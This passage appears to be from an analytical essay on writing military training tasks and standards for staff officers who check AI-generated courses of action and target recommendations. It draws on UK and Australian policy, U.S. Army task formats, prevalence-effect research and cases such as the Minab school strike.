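The UK Ministry of Defence's directive JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), is more specific about training than the American policies. It calls appropriate training "critical", both for operating a system and for understanding its behavior, performance and limits. Users should also learn to "calibrate their trust" under different conditions, relying on the system more where it performs well and less where it performs badly. The directive extends this to people who decide whether to employ an AI system.

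It also recommends that training cover many different scenarios. Some should be edge cases, meaning rare or extreme situations, that put people and machine under strain and force them to fall back on other ways of working. For important or risky decisions, a subject matter expert should additionally check the AI's output. A trainer could build an exercise from this guidance by putting the scenarios into the conditions and perhaps making the expert's check a step.

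It is unclear how much of this is compulsory. The directive uses "must" for requirements and "should" for recommended practice. It calls training on trust and edge cases "critical" and "essential" but uses neither "must" nor "should" for it, and it recommends the expert check rather than requiring it. The firm requirement is that staff receive "appropriate training and supervision" until they have acquired "sufficient competence". When the directive was published in November 2024, the UK Ministry of Defence had no set competency profiles for AI-specific roles, so it left leaders to decide what "sufficient" meant. The cover note describes the directive as in many ways an ideal end state, with many of the supporting tools still in development. In a later report, the ministry still called it the principal policy framework for adopting AI.

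### An Australian proposal for the ninety-second decision

The most detailed public attempt to turn policy into procedure is a 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion website. It introduces the problem with a scene in which a coalition partner's AI model recommends a target with a confidence score of 0.94. An Australian commander has ninety seconds to authorize the strike, and the legal officer has thirty of those seconds to give advice. With no procedure to follow, the commander asks the legal officer whose standard applies and improvises a question for the partner's intelligence staff. The strike goes well, but the commander spends six months wondering whether the process was right.

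The author mainly argues that published Australian doctrine doesn't yet state the standard for such a commander. The March 2026 defense AI policy sets out principles, and the two doctrine publications on targeting and the law of armed conflict, where the author would expect a standard, don't supply one. As with the American record, this claim covers only what Australia has published. The author acknowledges that doctrine is under review but doubts it will be ready before the next deployment.

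The author wants institutions to ask whether operators "still think clearly" under the pull of a recommendation, as well as whether they followed the procedure. As an example, the author cites Lavender, a system the Israeli military used in Gaza. Israeli intelligence officers reportedly approved its recommendations after twenty seconds, which the author calls a cognitive failure. The Israeli military disputes the reporting and describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. As the author argues, the case for checking operators' thinking doesn't depend on the twenty-second figure, but the diagnosis of a cognitive failure does.

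The article proposes that the Australian defense department publish a matrix with three dimensions:

- **Targeting phase:** intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance; target development; target acquisition; target engagement; or effects assessment.
- **Tempo:** deliberate, dynamic or time-sensitive.
- **AI role:** decision support, recommendation, or recommendation with execution. "Decision support" is narrower here than usual, since it excludes recommendations.

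The matrix combines five phases, three tempos and three roles into 45 cells. Each cell would hold a procedural standard, but the author doesn't fill in any of them, so in training terms the matrix sorts the conditions without setting the standards. This sorting is reasonable, since slow and fast decisions need different rules. But two decisions in the same cell could still differ in the tool's known weaknesses and in the other evidence available.

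The author also drafts five procedures for units to try:

| Procedure | What people would do | What the unit would still have to specify |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence call-and-response | The operator states the recommendation, confidence score, model and data origin; the commander acknowledges each before authorizing | Wording, point in the targeting cycle, named authority, record |
| Bias flag | Someone tags a target if the training data is of unknown origin or from a partner, or if the model has changed recently; the strike may proceed, with different documentation and review | Who flags, categories, form of the record, threshold for review |
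| Second pair of eyes | A second authority considers strikes above a set threshold, such as a level of likely civilian harm | Threshold, rank and role, maximum delay, record |
| Legal officer's script | The legal officer asks five questions and the commander acknowledges them | Authority of the script, documentation, local changes |
| After-action review | The unit records the model, confidence score, checks and data flags; higher formations collect the records to improve doctrine | Who convenes the review, how long to keep records, how often to combine them, route into doctrine |

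The legal officer would ask whether the target is lawful based on evidence independent of the AI, and whether the attack is proportionate given the estimated collateral damage. The remaining questions are where the data came from, whether Australian rules of engagement authorize the strike regardless of the partner's standard, and what the commander would ask with ten more seconds.

These are one author's proposals, not Australian doctrine. The article calls them "exemplars only" and doesn't report a trial of any of them. An evaluator could easily score the call-and-response, but a commander can repeat all four items correctly and still approve a bad target. The legal officer's question about independent evidence comes closer to testing judgment, because someone has to produce evidence that the model didn't supply. But thirty seconds for five questions leaves only six seconds for each question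 and its answer, so a unit would probably have to settle some of the questions before the recommendation arrived.

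## Writing the task and its conditions

Turning a policy or a proposed procedure into a training task begins with the task's title. TRADOC's *Systems Approach to Training Analysis* (2004) sets out the rules for titles. TRADOC, the Training and Doctrine Command, ran the U.S. Army's schools at the time and wrote the pamphlet for training developers, who draft outlines. The Army's 2025 circular on outlines still uses the same three elements of task, conditions and standards.

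### Testing the title

A task's title needs one action verb and an object. The title of a unit's task also needs a qualifier that gives the unit's type and level, such as "rifle company" for an attack. The verb has to describe something an evaluator can observe and measure. Training developers also expect a task to have a start and an end, and to be something people do for its own sake and not only as part of other work.

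| Test | "Exercise appropriate human judgment over AI recommendations" | "Evaluate an AI-generated course of action before the decision brief" |
|---|---|---|
| One action verb | Passes on grammar, but "exercise" could cover checking, weighing, approving or asking for help | Passes |
| Definite object | Fails: nobody hands over or produces a "judgment" that an evaluator could pick up | Passes: one proposed plan |
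| Start and end | Fails: it has neither | Passes: from receipt to a recorded decision |
| Observable | Fails | Partly passes: the thinking is invisible, but the checks and the record are not |
| Measurable | Fails: "appropriate" has no value | Passes if the standard states what the record must contain |
| Done for its own sake | Fails: people use judgment in order to plan or attack | Arguable: it is a stage of planning, but a distinct piece of staff work |

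The missing start and end do the most damage, because without them an evaluator doesn't know when to begin watching or when the officer has finished. In the rewritten version, the task starts when the officer receives a course of action (one possible plan) from an AI tool, before the meeting where the staff presents its options to the commander. It ends when the officer records a decision to accept the plan, change it, reject it or refer it to someone else. Changing or rejecting the plan is an override, and referring it is an escalation. The record should include a short reason, because otherwise the officer could still complete the task in four seconds by clicking "accept".

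The rewritten title covers much less than the policy does. It applies to plans but not to the building on the target list, which would need its own title, such as "Evaluate an AI-generated target nomination". A supply forecast would need another. Separate titles are probably right because the evidence, time and people involved differ in each case, but they turn one sentence of policy into several tasks.

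Starting the task when the officer receives the output also leaves out earlier human judgments. Suppose someone asked the tool for the fastest plan when the commander wanted the one with the fewest casualties. The plan might have no factual errors and still be the wrong plan. Giving the officer the original request along with the output would let the task cover some of these earlier judgments, but not the decision to use the tool.

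### The law of war as a precedent

The U.S. Army's *Soldier's Manual of Common Tasks* (2015) already turns a much older norm into a task, 181-COM-1001, "Conduct Operations According to the Law of War". Its conditions place the soldier in a deployed unit with a mission that the law of war governs. The standard is to "identify, understand, and comply with" that law, recognize violations and take appropriate action, including notifying the authorities.

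The task has five performance steps. The soldier identifies the key elements of the law, describes a soldier's duty to obey it, identifies its basic principles (such as military necessity and proportionality), identifies the ten "Soldier's Rules" and identifies actions that prevent violations. The five performance measures are the same steps in the past tense, so an evaluator marks whether the soldier "identified" or "described" each item. None of the measures covers complying with the law, although the standard requires it. Under the instructions, the evaluator tests the soldier at the end of law-of-war training and doesn't have to use a scenario, so a soldier can earn a GO by recalling the material without making any decisions.

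An earlier version for leaders, in the U.S. Army's *Warrior Leader Skills, Level 2, 3, and 4* (2008), went a little further. On three of its eleven measures, the evaluator marks whether the leader "employed actions", for example to protect civilians or prisoners, and on the other eight, what the leader "listed". But the evaluator again gives the test at the end of a class, with no scenario, so it's hard to see what actions there would be to mark. One garbled line also puts "engagement of lawful targets" among the things the leader should have prevented.

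This precedent shows that a norm can have a task number, conditions, a standard and a place in the annual training plan, yet people can end up being scored only on what they can recite. An AI task could easily have the same problem. An officer would pass by listing the tool's limits and describing when to override it.

Two other tasks in these manuals are better models. "Resolve an Ethical Problem", in the 2008 manual, requires the evaluator to prepare a scenario that calls for an ethical decision. The scored measures include whether the soldier "chose a solution which reflected sound judgment and analysis". So the Army has already used the word "judgment" in a GO or NO GO format, but it didn't define "sound", so two evaluators with different views of the scenario could mark the same answer differently.

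The more useful model is the task directly after the law-of-war task in the 2015 manual, which is searching a person. The conditions state that the person "may or may not have weapons or contraband concealed". For the test, the evaluator gives a role player something to hide, and the soldier must find it to meet the standard. The hidden item works like a seeded error because the evaluator knows where it is, the soldier doesn't, and a proper search will find it. An AI task could copy nearly all of this, including the words "may or may not". The one weakness is that the evaluator always gives the role player something to hide, so a soldier who has read the manual knows there is something to find.

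### Where to put the requirement

The Army could write a separate task, add steps to its existing planning and targeting tasks, or keep those tasks' steps unchanged and add AI faults to their conditions.

A separate task is attractive mainly because people can practice it. Six officers could each evaluate ten AI-generated plans in an afternoon, without the rest of the headquarters, and a school could keep the results. But failing the task would not lower the brigade's rating for its mission-essential tasks. Qualified people would also have to write it. TRADOC asks for a "master" of the subject to do the analysis and a second expert to review it. It wants members from operational units on the boards that select critical individual tasks, and accepts instructors only as a last resort because they tend to favor what they teach. Few officers have used AI planning tools long enough to count as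 masters, and some of those who have are the instructors now building the courses.

Adding steps to existing tasks puts the check where the decision is made, and a critical step would count toward the rating. TRADOC's scheme allows this, since an individual task may also be a performance step in a collective one. However, many outlines would have to change. Different proponents own the tasks for planning, targeting, intelligence and supply, and each would have to agree to the change and draft it. A step that mentions AI would also be N/A in any unit without the tool. A line such as "verified the facts on which the plan depends against independent sources" would avoid that problem, because it applies equally to a plan written without AI.

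Putting faults into the conditions leaves the method of checking to the staff. If the AI tool places an enemy battalion on the wrong side of a river, the staff can discover this from a drone image, a phone call or an argument at the map table. Nobody has to write a new step, and a staff can't pass by only appearing to check. However, the outline would have no line for the evaluator to mark. A brigade might miss the fault and win the simulated battle anyway, or catch it and lose for other reasons, so the rating would not show whether it caught the fault. Commanders may also change local conditions, so a busy unit might quietly drop the faults.

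Faults in the conditions and a critical step in the existing task work much better together than alone, because the staff need something to find and the evaluator needs a place to record whether they found it. The separate task is still useful as individual practice for the officers who do most of the checking, but it is a poor place for the requirement itself.

### A full conditions statement

TRADOC divides a conditions statement into a cue, which starts the task, and a description of when, where and why people perform it and with what resources. The setting should be neither too generic nor too specific, and "in a combat environment" alone is not enough. In one TRADOC example, a unit builds a Bailey bridge, a prefabricated steel bridge, across a gap of 23.8 to 26.8 meters. That range is narrow enough to plan for but fits more than one river.

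For the evaluation of an AI-generated plan, a statement with a similar amount of detail might read:

> Division has ordered the brigade to seize a river crossing. The plans officer receives a course of action that the brigade's AI planning tool generated from the division order, current unit locations and the latest intelligence estimate. The decision brief starts in 60 to 120 minutes. The officer has the staff's request to the tool, the tool's version number, the date of its last update and a current list of its known limits, including poor travel-time estimates on unpaved roads. The officer also has the division order, a map, movement tables and the most recent reconnaissance report, and can call the intelligence, fires and supply sections. The commander may commit the whole brigade based on this plan, and an error in timing or boundaries could cause friendly artillery to hit friendly troops.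 The plan may or may not contain errors. The special conditions are (1) the tool works but has received no new data for six hours and (2) the tool is unavailable.

Each of these details changes what a competent officer would do. With two hours, the officer can call all three sections and rebuild the timeline by hand, but with ninety seconds, the officer can make perhaps one check. The stakes help decide which check comes first. Here it should be the timing and the boundaries, because errors there could kill friendly soldiers. The Australian matrix of targeting phases, tempos and AI roles could help a proponent decide how many such statements to write, but it would not supply these details.

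An officer who reads in the list of known limits that the tool is bad at unpaved roads will check the roads, but may then trust everything that isn't on the list. Some runs should therefore include a fault that the list doesn't mention. The sources used to check the tool also need to be independent of it. If the AI tool drew its unit locations from the same database that feeds the digital map, comparing the two only shows that the tool copied the data correctly.

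The outline needs the tool's version number because a software update can change which mistakes the tool makes. TRADOC sets no fixed date for reviewing a task and calls for an update when the way people perform it changes. If the Army-wide outline named one version, it could be out of date within weeks, so it should leave blanks for the version and the list of limits, and the unit should fill in both on the day. The completed outline would then also show which version the staff used when they passed.

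The condition statement doesn't mention seeded errors, because TRADOC requires conditions to describe performance in the field and forbids references to a training environment. The phrase "may or may not contain errors" is true in the field. The seeded errors themselves belong in the evaluator's setup instructions, as the hidden knife does.

### Working without the tool

The special conditions follow existing Army practice for gas masks and night vision devices. TRADOC defines a special condition as one that occurs occasionally and affects whether soldiers can meet the standard. It asks developers to record any resulting change to the standard. Without the AI tool, for example, the staff might have to produce two courses of action instead of four in the same time.

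In *What Must a Soldier Still Know?*, a Modern War Institute article, Reid (2026) argues more broadly for testing people without AI. Reid wants the Army to draw a "competence line" separating tasks that should move to machines, tasks that people and machines should do together, and skills that soldiers must keep without machine help. Commanders would also identify where human judgment has to guard against flawed AI output, then train and assess their soldiers accordingly.

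Officers need unaided skills partly because the tool may fail or the enemy may jam it. For this task, they also need some of those skills to check the tool at all. Some of the AI drafts in the 101st Airborne Division's trial had the wrong travel times. An officer who has only read the tool's estimates has nothing to compare them with, but one who has moved a convoy over similar roads, or calculated such a move by hand, has a fair chance of noticing the error.

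This helps to decide which tasks to train without AI. Staff officers should practice by hand the calculations and map work that they will later use to check the AI, such as travel times, fuel needs and the positions of boundaries. The case for unaided practice is weaker for skills that don't help them check the AI, such as putting an order into the Army's format. Unaided runs take time from other training, and a headquarters that expects to fight with AI can't spend half its training year without it. One option is for the staff to plan a small part of the operation by hand before opening the AI's version. Evaluators could then see what the officers can do alone and whether they notice where the two versions disagree.

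### Planting the errors

A seeded error needs a written answer key and a way for a competent officer to discover it with the sources and time in the conditions. Otherwise the test rewards luck. Different types of error require different preparation:

| Type of error | How designers could plant it | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | Add a bridge, unit or control measure that appears in no source | Looking for it in the order or on the map |
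| Stale data | Use an enemy position from twelve hours earlier and put a newer report in the folder | Comparing the times of the two reports |
| Wrong identification | Swap two unit designations, or label a bus depot as a military vehicle park | The original image, or a call to the unit |
| Omitted option | Remove a workable route or course of action | Building a list of options before reading the tool's list |
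| Overconfident score | Raise the score from 0.60 to 0.95 and leave the weak evidence unchanged | Opening the evidence behind the score |

Omitted options are the hardest to find, because the page contains nothing false. They are also the hardest to score, because an officer may have thought of the missing route and dismissed it for a good reason. Experienced planners should therefore agree beforehand that the route was worth presenting. A target with a confidence score of 0.95 can turn out to be wrong even if the score was reasonable, since a well-calibrated tool is wrong about one time in twenty at that level. The answer key should therefore list the fault as the mismatch between a high score and weak evidence, such as a single blurred image, regardless of whether the target turned out to be real.

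The best faults to plant are ones the tool actually makes. A designer could use the 101st captains' list of errors in their drafts almost unchanged. The AI may also make mistakes that nobody planned. Someone should check the output before the exercise and add any unplanned mistakes to the key, or an officer who catches a real error may receive a NO GO for rejecting a "sound" plan. Evaluators need to record every planted fault and remove them all afterward, particularly if the exercise runs on the same system the unit uses for operations.

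Obvious mistakes can do more harm to trust than subtle ones. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites an earlier study in which people thought a predictive model was less accurate when it failed on tasks described as easy than when it failed on difficult ones, and a second study with a similar result. A designer who has the tool misspell the name of the nearest city may teach officers to distrust its fuel calculations, even if those are excellent. Officers should meet some obvious mistakes, since real tools make them, but an exercise with mostly obvious mistakes would misrepresent the tool.

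### Rare faults and frequent ones

People are more likely to miss faults when faults are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, and most of the evidence comes from people searching images for a target such as a weapon or a tumor. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts an experiment with simulated baggage in which cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate from 7% to 30%. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists and airport security officers are susceptible too, and that drivers are less likely to notice road hazards when hazards become rare.

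A staff reading a plan has more time than someone searching an X-ray, and can discuss what it sees and ask for reasons. So the percentages may not carry over to a headquarters, but the direction of the effect probably does, because the cause seems to be general. According to Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, people who rarely meet a target mainly start to demand more evidence before they call something a target. Some also stop searching sooner. They don't become much worse at telling targets from harmless items.

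Signal detection theory separates these two things. Let H be the share of faulty recommendations that an officer flags and F the share of sound ones that the officer flags by mistake. The function z converts each share into a distance on the normal curve. Sensitivity, the ability to tell faulty from sound, is d′ = z(H) − z(F). The criterion, the amount of evidence the officer demands, is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]. The table shows an invented officer whose sensitivity never changes:

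| What the officer has come to expect | Faults missed | Sound recommendations flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faults are rare | 30% | 2% | 2.56 | 0.76 |
| Faults and sound output are equally common | 10% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 |
| Faults are everywhere | 2% | 31% | 2.56 | −0.77 |

The officer in the last row would hold up almost a third of the good plans, yet would score best if evaluators counted only the faults that officers catch. A headquarters with such an officer would soon stop using the tool or stop listening to the officer. Frequent seeding makes officers more likely to hold up good plans in this way.

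In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), a study of people who label data for AI systems, misses fell and false alarms rose as targets became more common. In one experiment, participants missed more than half of the targets when these made up 10% of the items, and raised false alarms on more than half of the harmless items when targets made up 90%. Pooling several people's judgments usually reduced the errors, but not in these two extreme cases. The arithmetic of a majority vote explains why. If three independent reviewers each miss 40% of faults, the majority misses about 35%, but if each misses 60%, the majority misses about 65%. A staff that expects clean output therefore can't rely on a majority vote to correct for inattention.

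Exercises, however, have to contain a higher rate of faults than operations do. If only one recommendation in a hundred is faulty, about two-thirds of exercises with forty recommendations will contain no faults, and the evaluators will have nothing to score. Because faults are more frequent in exercises, officers will probably look more alert in them than they are in routine operations.

Researchers have tried to keep people alert to rare targets, with modest success. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts, including pairing searchers and forcing them to slow down. Only one raised the detection of rare targets, and it also raised false alarms. It broke up long stretches of few targets and no feedback with short bursts in which targets were common and participants learned after each answer whether they were right. In breast screening,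 *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that seeding, or inserting known cases, did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen. Seeding is therefore better supported as a way to measure attention than to create it.

The timing of feedback also matters. Caruso and colleagues review several experiments in which people became more reluctant to report rare targets when they got feedback on every answer, apparently because they learned from a long run of confirmed harmless items how rare the targets were. Without feedback, the effect shrank or disappeared, and in some classification tasks it reversed, so that people began to count borderline items as targets. A staff whose judgment shifted this way might treat awkward wording as an error. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* notes that expectations from instructions and from experience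 influence searches differently, so warning officers about faults may not have the same effect as letting them encounter some.

For a headquarters, this suggests a practice session with many faults and immediate feedback, followed by a long scored exercise with few faults and no feedback until the after-action review. The scored exercise should include sound recommendations that look odd, such as an unusual but workable route, so that evaluators can count false alarms as well as misses. Evaluators should also record the fault rate on the completed outline, because catching every fault is easier when one recommendation in four is bad than when one in forty is, and a commander who sees only that two staffs each earned a T would not know which had the harder task.

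## Verification as a training standard

Verification means checking a recommendation against evidence that doesn't come from the same AI output. An evaluator can plant faults in an exercise and record which ones a staff catches, but the staff can catch a fault by luck or because one officer happens to have driven the road in question. The standard therefore also has to describe the check itself in terms an evaluator can observe.

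### What an evaluator can see

An evaluator can record which officer checked which claim, against which source and when, and what the officer wrote down. The record needs to identify the claim because most recommendations contain several. When the software nominates a building as a target, it implies at least that the building stands at those coordinates, that an enemy unit has used it, that the unit still does, and that few civilians are nearby. Confirming the coordinates, even to the nearest meter, does not show who is inside.

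For scoring, a critical claim is one that would change the decision if it were false. Designers should list these claims in the answer key before the exercise, so that a staff can't decide afterward that the claims it checked were the critical ones.

Opening a source, comparing it with the output and drawing the right conclusion are different actions, and an officer can fail at any of them. Suppose the AI-generated plan for the river crossing allows 40 minutes for a column to cover 18 kilometers of unpaved road. The plans officer opens the movement tables, finds a speed of 15 kilometers an hour for that kind of road, calculates 72 minutes and compares this with the tool's 40. She concludes that the tool's figure is wrong, and so is the artillery timetable built on it. But she could have read the row for paved roads by mistake, or calculated 72 minutes correctly and then assumed that the tool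 had used a shorter route.

An evaluator can see her open the tables, in person or in a software log, but can see the comparison only if she has to write down both figures. Writing them down takes a few seconds and is probably the most useful requirement in the standard. Her conclusion shows up in her decision and her reason for it, which need a separate standard.

The evaluator should write the figures down at the time rather than wait until the after-action review to ask whether the trainee checked, because people may honestly remember checks they didn't make. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, put 25 airline pilots in a flight simulator, where an automated message falsely reported an engine fire and the other instruments showed nothing wrong. Most of the pilots who shut the engine down later recalled at least one confirming sign that the simulator had never displayed.

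### When a second source is not a second source

Agreement between two sources is weak evidence if they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a tool is right 95% of the time, and a second source agrees with it in 95% of the cases where it is right. If the second source agrees with only 5% of the tool's mistakes, agreement raises the chance that the recommendation is right from 95% to 99.7%. If the second source draws on the same data and repeats 90% of the tool's mistakes, agreement raises that chance to only 95.3%, so an officer who spends four minutes on the check learns almost nothing from it.

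A second AI model may well share the first model's errors, even if another company built it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different providers. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but this result gives no reason to expect the remaining mistakes to be independent. If both models also read from the same military database, an outdated entry will mislead both.

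The clearest recent example is a strike that hit a primary school in the city of Minab on February 28, 2026, the first day of Operation Epic Fury, the US air and missile campaign against Iran. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* puts the deaths at more than 170, mostly students. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* gives an estimate of 120 children killed. News reports on a preliminary US military inquiry, summarized by Just Security, said that American forces were probably responsible and that the error came from outdated target coding by the Defense Intelligence Agency. As of late September, the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility.

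According to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of later American reporting, commercial satellite images from 2018 already showed brightly colored walls and a soccer field at the site. Analysts recorded the change in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, reportedly expected the Maven Smart System to flag outdated or inconsistent information. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying intelligence flaws.

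How far AI was to blame is disputed. According to the same summary, Pentagon investigators listed overreliance on AI among the causes. Unnamed sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame human error instead, and Newser's *Human error, not AI, blamed in Iran school strike* reports that the school was on a list of static military sites, where current AI tools are less involved. These accounts are partly compatible, because expecting a tool to catch stale data it wasn't built to catch is a human error.

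On either account, an officer who compared the target list with the database behind it would have found that they matched. Semafor notes that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target. Current imagery, the 2019 note or the school's own web page could have exposed the error, because none of them was based on the old coding.

Two sources are independent on a particular claim if neither took it from the other and they didn't both take it from a common origin. Sources are often independent on some claims but not others. An officer who looks at the drone image behind a recommendation can independently check the software's label, because she can see for herself whether the vehicle is a bus. She can't check whether the bus is still there, because the image is as old as the label. Exercise designers can trace each critical claim back to the sensor or person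 it came from and list in the key which sources count as independent.

### Measures and how staffs could game them

A standard could score how people checked, what they found, or how much time and effort the checking took. The thresholds below are illustrations, and a proponent would have to set the real ones by trial.

| Kind | Sample measure | How to pass without checking well | What makes that harder |
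|---|---|---|---|
| Process | The staff traced each critical claim to an independent source and recorded both values before the decision | Open the source, then copy the tool's value into both boxes | The evaluator repeats a sample of checks; in some cases the source's true value differs from the tool's |
| Outcome | The staff found at least 9 of 10 seeded errors | Doubt everything, or learn from the last unit where the errors are | Count sound output that the staff doubted; use new errors each time |
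| Cost: time | The median check took no more than four minutes | Approve without looking | Report the time only for checks with a complete record |
| Cost: false doubt | The staff wrongly doubted no more than 5% of sound recommendations | Doubt nothing | Score it only together with the outcome measure |

The process measure is the easiest for an evaluator to mark GO or NO GO, but a staff can meet it with paperwork alone. A summary of the log may look thorough even if the log shows that the staff opened twelve sources in a minute.

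Chance affects the outcome measure more than people might expect, even though this measure looks most like proof of competence. If each catch is independent, an officer who catches 80% of errors in the long run has a 38% chance of finding at least nine out of ten in a single exercise. An officer who catches 90% has a 26% chance of finding fewer than nine. Ten errors are too few to tell the two officers apart reliably, and adding more would make the exercise unlike real operations. It would be better to make the process measure critical in each exercise, treat the outcome as supporting evidence, and combine outcomes over several exercises.

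An evaluator should also give a GO to an officer who properly checks the tool's travel time and finds it correct. Otherwise the staff will learn that only finding faults earns credit, and will start reporting faults that aren't there.

### Forty recommendations and two analysts

Even a willing staff may not have time to check every recommendation. If a tool produces 40 recommendations an hour and a proper check takes four minutes, checking them all takes 160 analyst-minutes. Two analysts have 120 minutes between them, so they can check at most 30, and only if they do nothing else. At least ten recommendations go unchecked every hour, or 60 in a six-hour shift.

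A standard that ignores this arithmetic tests luck. If four of the 40 recommendations are faulty and the analysts pick 30 to check at random, there is about a 30% chance that all four are among them. Two analysts who caught every fault in the recommendations they checked would still fail a "find all four" standard about 70% of the time. The standard therefore has to specify which recommendations to check first.

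Analysts can reasonably start with the recommendations that could kill civilians or friendly troops. If ten of the 40 recommendations are in this group and each gets six minutes, checking them takes 60 of the 120 analyst-minutes. The remaining 60 minutes cover 15 more recommendations at four minutes each. The analysts should pick some of those 15 at random, so that no type of recommendation becomes permanently exempt from checking. The last 15 go forward marked "unchecked", because a commander will otherwise assume that everything on the list had the same scrutiny.

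The staff can't rely entirely on the tool to sort targets, though. If they sort by its estimate of civilian harm, a school that the database lists as a military compound will end up near the bottom of the list. The age of the newest evidence is a good second criterion because it doesn't depend on the label being right. A target with no recent imagery would then move up even if the tool estimated no civilian harm.

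A headquarters could also add a third analyst, which would bring the total time available to 180 minutes, more than enough to check all 40 recommendations. Limiting the tool to 30 recommendations an hour would also work. Cutting each check to three minutes would fit exactly on paper, but analysts would likely save that minute by shortening the comparison.

A minimum decision time, such as five seconds before anyone can approve a target, would be easy to enforce in software and would prevent the most reflexive approvals. But five seconds is not enough to open a second source, and an officer can let the time pass without deliberating. *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), an AutoPractices Project toolkit that 49 practitioners and experts helped to write, has a more demanding definition of human agency. It requires people to be able to understand a system's likely effects,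 to "deliberate and decide upon suitable actions in a timely manner", and to act in a way that can affect the system's use. A time budget is one way to test whether a particular staff can do this on a given night.

### The tempo of the Iran campaign

American officials agree that the campaign against Iran was fast. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief AI officer, told a House subcommittee in *Written Statement for the Record* that Maven and a companion data platform had enabled strikes on "upwards of 13,000 targets" and compressed targeting timelines "from days into seconds". He also reports that the time needed to synchronize targeting across the region fell from weeks to hours, so "seconds" presumably describes one part of the process. According to Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Central Command used the AI model Claude through Maven to generate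 and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

That is about 42 an hour, almost the same as in the example above. This rate alone doesn't prove that nobody checked. If each check took four minutes, three analysts could have kept up. If each took an hour, 42 people working at once would have been enough, and a major command may well have had that many.

Stanley's statement doesn't prove that anyone checked the targets, either. It contains no account of who checked them, against what, or for how long. Part of the appeal of these tools is that they need fewer people. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) notes that an Army corps used Maven to do with a 20-person team what had taken 2,000 people in 2003. It also quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, promising that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". That promise covers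 who decides, but a person can make a final decision without having checked anything.

Congress has struggled to learn more. Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026) describes a letter in which more than 120 House Democrats asked the defense secretary what role AI had in selecting targets and making legal determinations. NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used* reported that the lawmakers in charge of oversight couldn't say how AI was being used.

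*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a hearing in Washington on September 16, 2026, told members of Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. This appears to be the hearing described in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. The witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, a governance institute and a university ethics center, and none appeared for the Defense Department. Their warning is an informed argument about how speed affects checking. There is no public measurement of how long anyone at Central Command spent on a target.

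### The twenty-second approvals in Gaza

The hearing record also includes the article behind the best-known claim about time spent checking targets, though its inclusion doesn't mean the commission verified it. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six unnamed officers, reported in +972 Magazine that Israeli intelligence officers had often spent about 20 seconds on each person the Lavender system had marked as a suspected militant. The six said the check was mostly to make sure the target was male, and that the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

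The Israeli military rejected this account in a statement that The Guardian published the same month. It denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one, and it called Lavender a database. It said analysts must independently examine whether each target meets the legal definitions and the military's own restrictions.

The article's publication, its reliance on anonymous sources and the military's denial of its central claims are established. The 20 seconds, the 10% error rate and the content of the check remain allegations. The military's statement that it requires an independent examination is also only a claim about procedure, and staff can skip a required procedure. Neither side has published logs showing the time, source and result for each target, which could settle the matter.

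If the allegation is accurate, the short time was only part of the problem. At 20 seconds each, an officer could approve 180 targets an hour, compared with 15 at four minutes each. The officers in this account did make a check, possibly even against an independent source such as a recorded voice. But they checked whether the target was male, which is a poor test of whether he was a militant, so spending longer on the same question wouldn't have helped much. Under a training standard that required only "a check", these officers would have received a GO. The 20 seconds may also have been the last step after other analysts had spent hours on the same person, as the military's account roughly implies. An evaluator would therefore have to follow the whole chain, not just time the final step.

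### Whether people check, and what makes them check more

Recent experiments suggest that a course on AI doesn't reliably make people catch its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with access to a chatbot's advice and ordinary reference material. The researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases for half of the doctors. Those doctors scored about 73% on average, against 85% for the doctors with error-free advice. All the doctors had been trained, so the study can't show whether training helped, but it clearly wasn't enough to stop the errors from lowering their scores.

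In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions in a labeling task. Participants who had to correct the errors they flagged, not just flag them, engaged less and accepted more wrong suggestions. People who were skeptical of AI beforehand caught errors more reliably. If an officer can accept a target with one click but has to write a paragraph to question it, the extra writing will probably produce automation bias. The verification record should take the same effort whether the tool is right or wrong.

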